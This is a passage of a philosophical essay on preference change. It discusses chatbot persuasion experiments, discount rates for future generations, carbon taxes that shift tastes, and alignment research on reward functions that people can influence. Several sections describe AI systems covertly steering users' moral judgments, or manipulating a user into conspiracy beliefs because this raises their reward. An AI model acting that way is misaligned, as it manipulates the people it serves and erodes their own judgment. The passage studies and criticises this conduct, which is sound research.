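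Ammann therefore proposes to ask whether a change was *legitimate*, roughly as political philosophers ask whether a government came to power by an acceptable procedure. A change is more legitimate the more the person directed it, and the more able they were to slow, stop or redirect it. Viktor's change does badly by this standard. He chose to go on the retreat, but once he was there the leaders punished him for the doubts that might have led him to leave. Maya had to read the books, but she could criticise them, compare her teacher's opinions with other people's, and go on hating novels without penalty.

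This test gives the most plausible answers, but it has difficulties. A toddler can't inspect or resist being taught not to hit people. One can reply that a good upbringing leaves children able to question it later, while the sect would train them not to. That seems right, though it means judging the upbringing partly by what comes afterwards. The test is also too strict about changes that nobody can stop halfway, such as becoming a parent, even when someone chooses the change knowing what it involves.

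The more basic limitation is that a legitimate change need not be an improvement. Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Someone could acquire that preference gradually and freely, with every opportunity to stop. To say that he now wants something worse, we need a standard for what he wants as well as for how he came to want it.

Followers of Hume and followers of Parfit would disagree about that standard. Both could call Maya's change an improvement, the Humeans because novels help her understand her friends and the Parfitians because novels are worth reading in any case. But they would disagree about a man who cares only about grass.

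The process matters in any case for someone trying to influence another person. A teacher may be mistaken about the value of novels. If Maya is free to disagree, she has some chance of noticing the mistake, a chance the sect's leaders have denied Viktor.

### Chatbots and moral judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case somewhere between Maya's and Viktor's. The researchers recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scenario again. About two weeks later, 47 of them completed a follow-up.

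For four of the scenarios, the chatbot had secret instructions to get the participant to change their rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four scenarios, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
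|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot was set to push, and were still shifted two weeks later. Participants rated the persuading and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take to mean that participants were unaware of the influence. That doesn't follow, because a participant could notice that a chatbot was steering the conversation and still find it no more or less convincing than one that chatted about cats. Asking participants directly what they had noticed would have been a better test.

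The sample was small and young, with an average age of 23, and only about half of the participants had rated any scenario low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Participants only rated brief descriptions, and nobody observed whether they behaved differently. Their ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed much less consistently. The title therefore overstates the findings when it says that the conversations changed people's values.

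Ratings near the ends of a scale also tend to drift back towards the middle when people answer again, and because the chatbot usually pushed towards the middle, this drift could look like the chatbot's influence. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked at the neutral scenarios that people had rated above 5. Those ratings held steady during the session, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. But they fell over the following two weeks, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The difference made by the chatbot's arguments for leniency therefore seems to have shrunk, although Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger. Since the neutral chats never touched on the moral scenarios, the experiment also can't show whether five minutes of open discussion would have moved people just as far.

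The four tests give a mixed result for this case. The chatbot's instructions were to raise considerations such as foreseeable harm, the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure they were under, and to avoid accusations. A good teacher would raise the same things, and some participants may have ended up with better-informed judgments. But the chatbot concealed its aim, so participants couldn't inspect the process properly. Which way it argued also didn't depend on the merits of the case. Two people who rated the same manager at 4 and 6 would have heard opposite arguments, and might have ended up with each other's ratings. A teacher can argue against whatever a student says as an exercise, but the student normally knows that it is one.

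In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to look for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they measured the potential for "value judgment distortion", which they define as the user handing moral judgments over to the AI. A conversation has no such potential if the AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. The potential is moderate if the user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong, and severe if they hand over their moral judgment systematically.

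According to Anthropic, the potential was severe in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate in about 1 in 210 and mild in about 1 in 70. In typical cases, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, or whether a partner was being manipulative. The AI gave a confident verdict, such as calling the partner toxic, and the users accepted it. The AI seldom gave these verdicts without being asked.

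These figures are for conversations that *could* distort someone's values. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in the main sample of anyone making a moral judgment that went against their own values. Their method could detect such a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, so it may have missed many.

They also examined a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings were lower than average when there were signs that a user had actually made a distorted value judgment or acted against their values. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly. Checking whether people approve afterwards therefore seems to detect some bad changes, but not those the person hasn't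 recognised.

The definition assumes that a user has values of their own for the AI to displace. Sharma and colleagues say that each person has to discover these for themselves. That fits someone like Ines, who found out what she had wanted for years, but it fits less well when a user has no settled view, for instance about whether it was wrong to miss a friend's wedding for a job interview. A confident verdict from the AI might then supply a judgment that the user had played almost no part in forming, even though it wouldn't distort an existing one. The classification would still detect this if it happened regularly, because it depends on who did the judging.

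## How can satisfying present preferences harm the future?

A user who lets a chatbot decide whether a partner was in the wrong bears most of the consequences. But when a whole society acts on its present preferences, many of the consequences fall on people who had no say, including people not yet born. Acting on those preferences can also change what people want later, so that nobody misses what they have lost. A system built to give people what they want may score better, by its own measure, if it changes what they want or keeps their wants from changing.

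Under version 2 of the common view, a person who cares nothing about the year 2200 can rationally ignore it, so the harm does not show that anyone is acting irrationally. It is a problem for the related view that a government should do whatever best satisfies its citizens' present preferences.

### People who can't express a preference

Economists usually measure the public's preferences by what people pay, or say they would pay, for things. Norton, Costanza and Bishop (1998) note in *The evolution of preferences* that unborn generations can't reveal or express preferences. Their interests count only as far as living people care about them, and living people usually give a harm less weight the later it comes.

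Across generations, the exponential formula for discounting produces very small weights:

| Discount rate per year | Weight of a harm in 100 years | Weight of a harm in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/2.7 | 1/7.3 |
| 3% | 1/19 | 1/369 |

Suppose a waste store will leak in 200 years and do £1 million of damage. At a discount rate of 3% a year, it is worth spending no more than about £2,700 today to prevent the leak, compared with about £137,000 at 1%.

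Economists discount for two quite different reasons. One is impatience, or pure time preference, which gives a harm less weight merely because it comes later. The other is that later people may be richer, and a richer person suffers less from losing a pound. The usual formula adds the two together:

discount rate = impatience + η × growth

Here growth is the yearly rise in consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a person who is twice as rich gets half as much out of an extra pound. With growth of 2% a year, people in 100 years will be about seven times as rich as people today, so a pound will matter about a seventh as much to them. Impatience of 1% a year divides this weight by another 2.7, to about 1/20, which is close to the figure for 3% in the table.

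The growth part of the rate treats future people as it would treat equally rich people alive today, so it isn't unfair to them. But it assumes that they will be richer. If consumption shrank by 0.5% a year instead, a pound lost in 100 years would matter about 1.65 times as much as a pound lost now. The argument also works better for money than for lives, since being rich doesn't make dying from poisoned water less bad.

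Impatience is harder to defend. Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and Sidgwick thought it irrational even within one life. Between generations, it also harms people who don't share the benefit. A person who spends their retirement savings at thirty at least enjoyed the money, whereas a generation that discounts the leak keeps the money and leaves other people with poisoned water. The *Stern Review*, a 2006 report on climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government, therefore did not discount for impatience. It included only 0.1% a year for the chance that humanity would not survive, which already implies a risk of nearly 10% per century.

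On the other side, the economist Stephen Marglin argued in 1963 that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens. William Nordhaus criticised the *Stern Review* for using a much lower discount rate than people's saving and investment imply. If citizens aren't willing to save that much for their own grandchildren, an economist who sets impatience near zero replaces their preferences with his or her own. Setting impatience at exactly zero also means that almost any sacrifice today could be worth making if it brought a tiny gain to every later generation, because there may be thousands of them.

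A third argument for discounting relies on investment returns rather than impatience. If investments return 3% a year, £2,700 invested today will grow to about £1 million in 200 years, enough to pay for the damage from the leak. This is a good reason not to waste money on poor projects. But the argument works only if somebody keeps the money invested for 200 years and gives it to the victims, and if money can make up for what they have lost.

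I think Marglin's argument shows at most who is entitled to decide. Citizens may have the right to neglect the leak, but that doesn't make the damage smaller. The worry about excessive sacrifice is more serious. It supports some partiality towards the living, but not a constant yearly discount. Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* that people may care more about their own children than about strangers, but that this partiality depends on relationships, not dates. At 3% a year, a person harmed in 2126 counts about 19 times as much as a person harmed in 2226, though both are strangers to almost everyone alive today.

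### Preferences that depend on the policy

Even if we could survey people who will live in 2126, their answers would depend on what we do before then. Norton and colleagues are mainly concerned with this problem. They criticise the principle of consumer sovereignty, under which economists take people's preferences as given and satisfy them as efficiently as possible. They accept the principle for short-term questions, when tastes barely change, but think it misleading for policies whose effects last for generations.

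Norton and colleagues distinguish four degrees of the principle. In the strongest, preferences never change, as Stigler and Becker assumed. A weaker version treats them as fixed for the length of a study. The third accepts that they change but holds that no politician, scientist or activist may tell people what to want. They defend the fourth, which lets citizens criticise one another's preferences in public and try to change them by democratic means.

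Efficiency alone doesn't protect later generations. Economists call an economy efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Many ways of using up a resource over time meet this condition, including some that leave nothing for later generations. Tastes can also change much faster than nature can adapt. When a New Orleans chef made blackened redfish popular, the sudden demand threatened to destroy the redfish fishery in the Gulf of Mexico.

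The economist Robert Solow wrote that the preferences of future generations are "none of our business". Suppose we turn every wilderness into farms and mines. If later people want to walk in wild places, they can blame us. But they may never want this, and may be perfectly happy with theme parks. Norton and colleagues think we would have harmed them greatly in either case. They add that nobody would give up much to protect whales if they expected the next generation to kill the whales for profit, so people who pay for conservation are already trying to influence what their descendants value.

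A theory that counts only satisfied preferences can't explain the harm in the theme-park case, because the case resembles the contentment pill, except that one generation gives the pill to another. On Rabinowicz's object interpretation, however, living people who want the forests to survive even if nobody misses them can regard the loss of the forests as bad. Norton and colleagues conclude that if preferences change, value can't come entirely from preferences. This doesn't follow, because someone could hold that the preferences of the living determine the value of the forests. On that view, though, the forests are safe only as long as enough living people care about them.

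As a remedy, they propose making policy in two repeating stages. In a "reflective" stage, citizens and scientists discuss what is at risk, reconsider what they want and choose a rule for the kind of problem they face. In an "action" stage, officials apply the rule. The rule might be a comparison of costs and benefits, or a safe minimum standard, which protects a resource unless the cost would be unacceptable. If the results are unwelcome, citizens return to the reflective stage, where they can change the rule or their goals.

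The residents of a desert city with a shrinking water supply might love green lawns. If the city charged them the full cost of the water, many would turn off their sprinklers and feel deprived. The city could also plant a public garden of native species, run courses on dry gardening, and let neighbours copy one another. Residents might then use less water and like their gardens just as much.

This sounds attractive, but a property developer could use similar methods to teach people to love built-up landscapes. Norton and colleagues rely on the democratic process to tell the two apart. They suspect that many calls for such campaigns will disguise narrow interests, and admit that no test is foolproof. They also point out that advertisers manipulate preferences every day, so people's tastes wouldn't develop freely even if the government stayed out. This is true, though a government can reach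 every schoolchild and most advertisers can't. The unborn also can't take part in the democratic discussion, just as they can't take part in the market.

### Carbon taxes that change tastes

Climate economists have studied what happens when a policy changes the preferences of the people it affects, which they call endogenous preferences. Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences*, model a consumer who divides their spending between a clean good and a dirty one:

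U = [(a × C)^γ + ((1 − a) × D)^γ]^(1/γ)

C and D are the amounts of the clean and dirty goods. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, measures how easily one good can replace the other, and a, also between 0 and 1, measures how much the consumer appreciates the clean good. A tax on the dirty good normally works only by raising its price. In this model, a tax of size t can also change the consumer's appreciation of the clean good, from a to a + b × t. If b is positive, the tax "crowds in" green preferences, perhaps because people see it as a sign that pollution matters. If b is negative, the tax crowds them out, perhaps because people feel they have paid for the right to pollute.

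Suppose that both goods cost 1, a is 0.3 and γ is 0.5. Without a tax, the consumer buys three units of the clean good for every seven of the dirty one. The government wants them to buy equal amounts. The lowest tax that achieves this depends on b:

| Effect of the tax on preferences | Tax needed, as a share of the price |
|---|---|
| Crowds in green preferences (b = 0.1) | 39% |
| No effect (b = 0) | 53% |
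| Crowds out green preferences (b = −0.1) | 100% |

Mattauch and colleagues prove that the tax needed to reach a fixed target is lower than usual if the tax strengthens green preferences and higher if it weakens them. In their simulations, no tax is high enough to reach an ambitious target if it weakens those preferences strongly.

Evidence is mixed on whether environmental taxes weaken or strengthen people's own motivation to protect the environment. Bruno Lanz and colleagues found in 2018 that a carbon price of £19 a tonne on food weakened shoppers' own motivation so much that the price would have to rise by as much as £48 to make up for it. But Frank Convery and colleagues found that Ireland's tax on plastic bags strengthened environmental values. *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* (Konc, Mattauch and Stern, 2022) also describes a simulation in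 which people copy the tastes of those around them. These changes in preference made a carbon tax 38% more effective, though that figure depends on how strongly the simulated people influence one another.

The same reasoning applies to transport. People who move from a city with good public transport to one built around cars tend to own fewer cars than their new neighbours, which suggests they learned their preferences in the first city. A government that counts only the journeys a new tram line will replace may undervalue the line, because some children who grow up beside it will never want a car.

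But are people better off with the new preferences? Mattauch and colleagues show that when dirty goods are too cheap, a consumer can be better off liking them more, because someone who loves what is cheap gets more satisfaction from the same income. If satisfaction were all that mattered, a government that couldn't raise the price of petrol might do better to encourage a love of driving. In their main results, the climate target rules this out, but the model takes that target from outside people's preferences as consumers. To compare well-being under different preferences, they suggest using people's meta-preferences or the strength of their satisfaction, or converting each set of preferences into an equivalent income. The first two meet the same difficulties as they did with the contentment pill and Nora's choice about having a child. The third requires a choice of reference prices, and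 different prices can give different answers.

### Systems that change the preferences they serve

A carbon tax changes preferences as a side effect, but an AI system that learns from experience may change them because doing so raises its score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear formal account of this. Developers often train an AI system to maximise a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the system might do according to how much a person likes it. They usually assume that the person has a single reward function that stays the same. Carroll and colleagues instead allow it to change, including as a result of the system's own actions.

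The main example is Bob, who isn't interested in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown the content at −100. After it, he scores being left alone at −100 and being shown the content at 100. If the system stops showing him the content, he returns to his original state.

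Suppose the system has to maximise the sum of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at the time. The first piece of conspiracy content costs 100, but Bob enjoys every later piece:

| Number of steps | Total if the system leaves Bob alone | Total if it always shows him conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, the system does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It can do this without any interest in conspiracies or wish to deceive him, because changing Bob is the easiest way to get high scores, as taking a pill was for the man who wanted to live by the sea. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximize clicks over a long period have roughly this objective.

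One remedy is to score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, the system will not draw him into them. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep feeding him conspiracy content, and would draw him back in even if he lost interest by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will say that he wants more.

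Serving someone's initial preferences can also lead them to give up those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant motivates him to become one. He hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because that is what he originally wanted. A supporter of version 2 could reply that Derek had accepted the unhappiness in advance. His acceptance is a reason to let him try poetry, but it is a poor reason to keep encouraging him once he wants to stop.

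One could also give the system a shorter horizon, so that it never collects the later rewards for changing Bob. With a horizon of only one or two steps, the system leaves him alone. But a shorter horizon makes other cases worse. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users distrust the site later, so a system with a one-step horizon will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, and find a flaw in every one:

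| Preferences the system serves | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to change the person. |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so it can pay even more to change the person. |
| Those the person had at the start | The system can lock them in, or push the person into a life they come to hate. |
| Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | The system can't help the person improve on that course, and may still influence them badly. |
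| Those at each moment, with a ban on altering how they would have developed | The system may be able to do almost nothing. |
| Those at the present step, ignoring all later steps | Quick manipulation still pays, and the system is less capable. |
| One set that somebody has picked out as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still push the person away from it. |
| All those the person could come to have, with no action that any of them ranks below doing nothing | The system may be able to do nothing at all. |

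The last objective, their own proposal, is the most cautious. It forbids the system from showing Bob conspiracy theories, because his original preferences oppose it. It also forbids an AI personal trainer from nudging Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want to be nudged then, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more nudges.

Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge her and hardly anyone would want the system to convert Bob. A formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. We could add the kind of information used in Ammann's test of legitimacy, which concerns how each change happens, such as whether the system conceals anything and how easily the person can stop. Carroll and colleagues accept that such facts matter but doubt that developers could capture all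 of them in a reward function.

The examples are tiny and their numbers are invented, so they prove that each objective *can* fail but don't show how often it would. A critic could also say that if Bob's later scores really are 100, he is better off and we should stop objecting. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add up the scores of two different versions of Bob, which many philosophers and economists dispute. Letting the original Bob raise his objection from −100 to −1,000 because so many years are at stake doesn't help either. The converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and so on without end.

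### Anchoring people to their past preferences

Lock-in can also happen gradually and across a whole population. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from July, models a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values and updates it a little at every step. Changing circumstances pull the user's values towards whatever would now serve the user best, while the assistant pulls them back towards its record.

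If circumstances change at a steady pace, the record always trails the user, because the assistant learns from what the user valued before. The assistant therefore holds the user back slightly at every step. The user falls further behind until the pull of circumstances is strong enough to balance this, and then stays at that distance:

steps behind = (p + l) / (l × w)

Here p is the strength of the assistant's pull, l is how fast it updates its record, and w is how fast people adapt to circumstances by themselves. In the model's default settings, l is 0.1 and w is 0.05. The last column of the table adds the assumption that institutions adjust to people's values as fast as people adjust to circumstances.

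| Strength of the assistant's pull | How far people lag behind circumstances | Pace of social change, as a share of the pace outside forces would set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 100 steps | 1/6 |

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, a stronger pull always makes people fit their circumstances less well. In their simulations, it also slows recovery from a sudden shock. They call the effect in the last column "double stagnation", because people who change slowly also slow the institutions that respond to them.

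Users would have trouble noticing any of this, because the distance between a user and the assistant's record is 10 steps at these settings, however strong the pull is. A user who judges the assistant by how well it seems to know them will be equally pleased whether it leaves them 40 or 100 steps behind.

The paper's remedy is to weaken the assistant's pull when its user has fallen far behind, and to make it update its record faster. This works well in the simulations, although Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could make real systems swing back and forth. The larger difficulty is that the assistant has to measure how far its user is from the values that circumstances call for. Nobody has such a measure, and people disagree about what it should contain. Tomašev and colleagues assume in their model that there is a best set of values for every moment.

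The proof also depends heavily on that assumption. People who lag 100 steps behind are doing harm if society is becoming fairer, but the same lag may protect them if it is sliding into tyranny. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral duty, but in their model resistance always counts as a loss.

### The case for leaving preferences alone

Defenders of consumer sovereignty think the people who want to improve others' preferences are often more dangerous than the preferences themselves. From the nineteenth century to the late twentieth, Canada sent Indigenous children to residential schools to make them give up the languages and ways of life that their families valued, and officials called this progress. A rule against judging people's preferences would have prohibited the policy without anyone having to win an argument about which way of life was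 better.

Robert Sugden, an economist, gives the idea a firmer basis in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He argues that people want the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, and that they don't have to justify their wants or keep them constant. On his view, economists should stop advising an imaginary kindly ruler and instead recommend arrangements that citizens could all accept for their mutual benefit. Viktor Vanberg, who works on the economics of constitutions, extends this from consumers to citizens. People choose the rules they live under as well as goods, and both should be judged by whether those people agree to them. Residents of the desert city, for example, could vote to limit everyone's water use and still want lawns.

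Norton and colleagues try to show that even democrats can't always take preferences as given. They imagine a country where most people believe that the world will end in ten years unless they sacrifice the first-born child of every unbelieving family. Nobody in the minority would treat the preference for this sacrifice as beyond criticism, but a defender of consumer sovereignty doesn't have to either. The preference rests on a false belief, which anyone may try to correct, and the policy would violate the children's rights. The example is more useful against the crude idea, held by neither Sugden nor Vanberg, that governments should add up preferences and satisfy the larger total.

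Their approach does less to protect people who are not yet born. If opportunity is what matters, a person in 2226 who can't visit any wilderness has lost some of it. But nobody can make an agreement with that person, so present consumers can use up later consumers' opportunities without breaking one. The approach also gives little basis for objecting to Bob's conversion. If he is entitled to whatever he turns out to want, the system that converted him has given him a great many opportunities. An objection would need an additional rule about how others may influence him.

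There is also a case for protecting present values from change. People care about things that their descendants could come to despise, such as religious freedom or the decent treatment of prisoners. Values can drift without anyone choosing the direction, through small shifts in what people see and whom they imitate. Unchecked, this drift could lead a society to bring back slavery. The young Russian socialist had good reason to fear what he would become, and a society can also fear what it will become. But a society that had permanently fixed its values in 1700 would still have slavery.

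Writers on the long-term future, including the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, have mostly worried about lock-in on this scale, possibly caused by advanced AI. Carroll and colleagues describe lock-in that affects one person using one system, though they note that the two kinds might overlap if many people used such a system for long enough.

Each remedy leaves some of these dangers in place. Setting impatience to zero gives later people's losses their full weight, but it doesn't stop us from shaping their tastes so that they never notice what they have lost. In 2015 Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner to speak for people who can't yet vote. A commissioner can defend their need for clean water with some confidence, but has to guess what else they will value. Public debate lets people correct bad preferences, but a majority can also use it to impose bad ones, and the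 resulting decisions will bind people who took no part in it.

The choice is starker for systems that serve individuals. A system that follows every change in a person's preferences can't lock them in, but it may have an incentive to manipulate them. One that sticks to the person's initial preferences has less incentive to turn an uninterested Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but if he already is one, it may keep him from ever changing his mind. A system that acts only with the approval of all Bob's possible selves avoids both manipulation and lock-in. But it won't help Diana get off the couch, and Bob can still find conspiracy theories elsewhere.

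Some constitutions deal with a similar problem by slowing change down. To amend Sweden's fundamental laws, parliament normally has to pass the same text twice, with a general election in between. A passing enthusiasm may fade in that time, but a lasting change of mind will still lead to an amendment. An assistant could similarly act on small changes in its user's preferences at once and wait for the user to confirm large ones later. This guards against both manipulation and permanent lock-in better than following every change or none. However, it doesn't help against an influence that lasts longer than the delay, and it prolongs the suffering of people harmed by the old rule.
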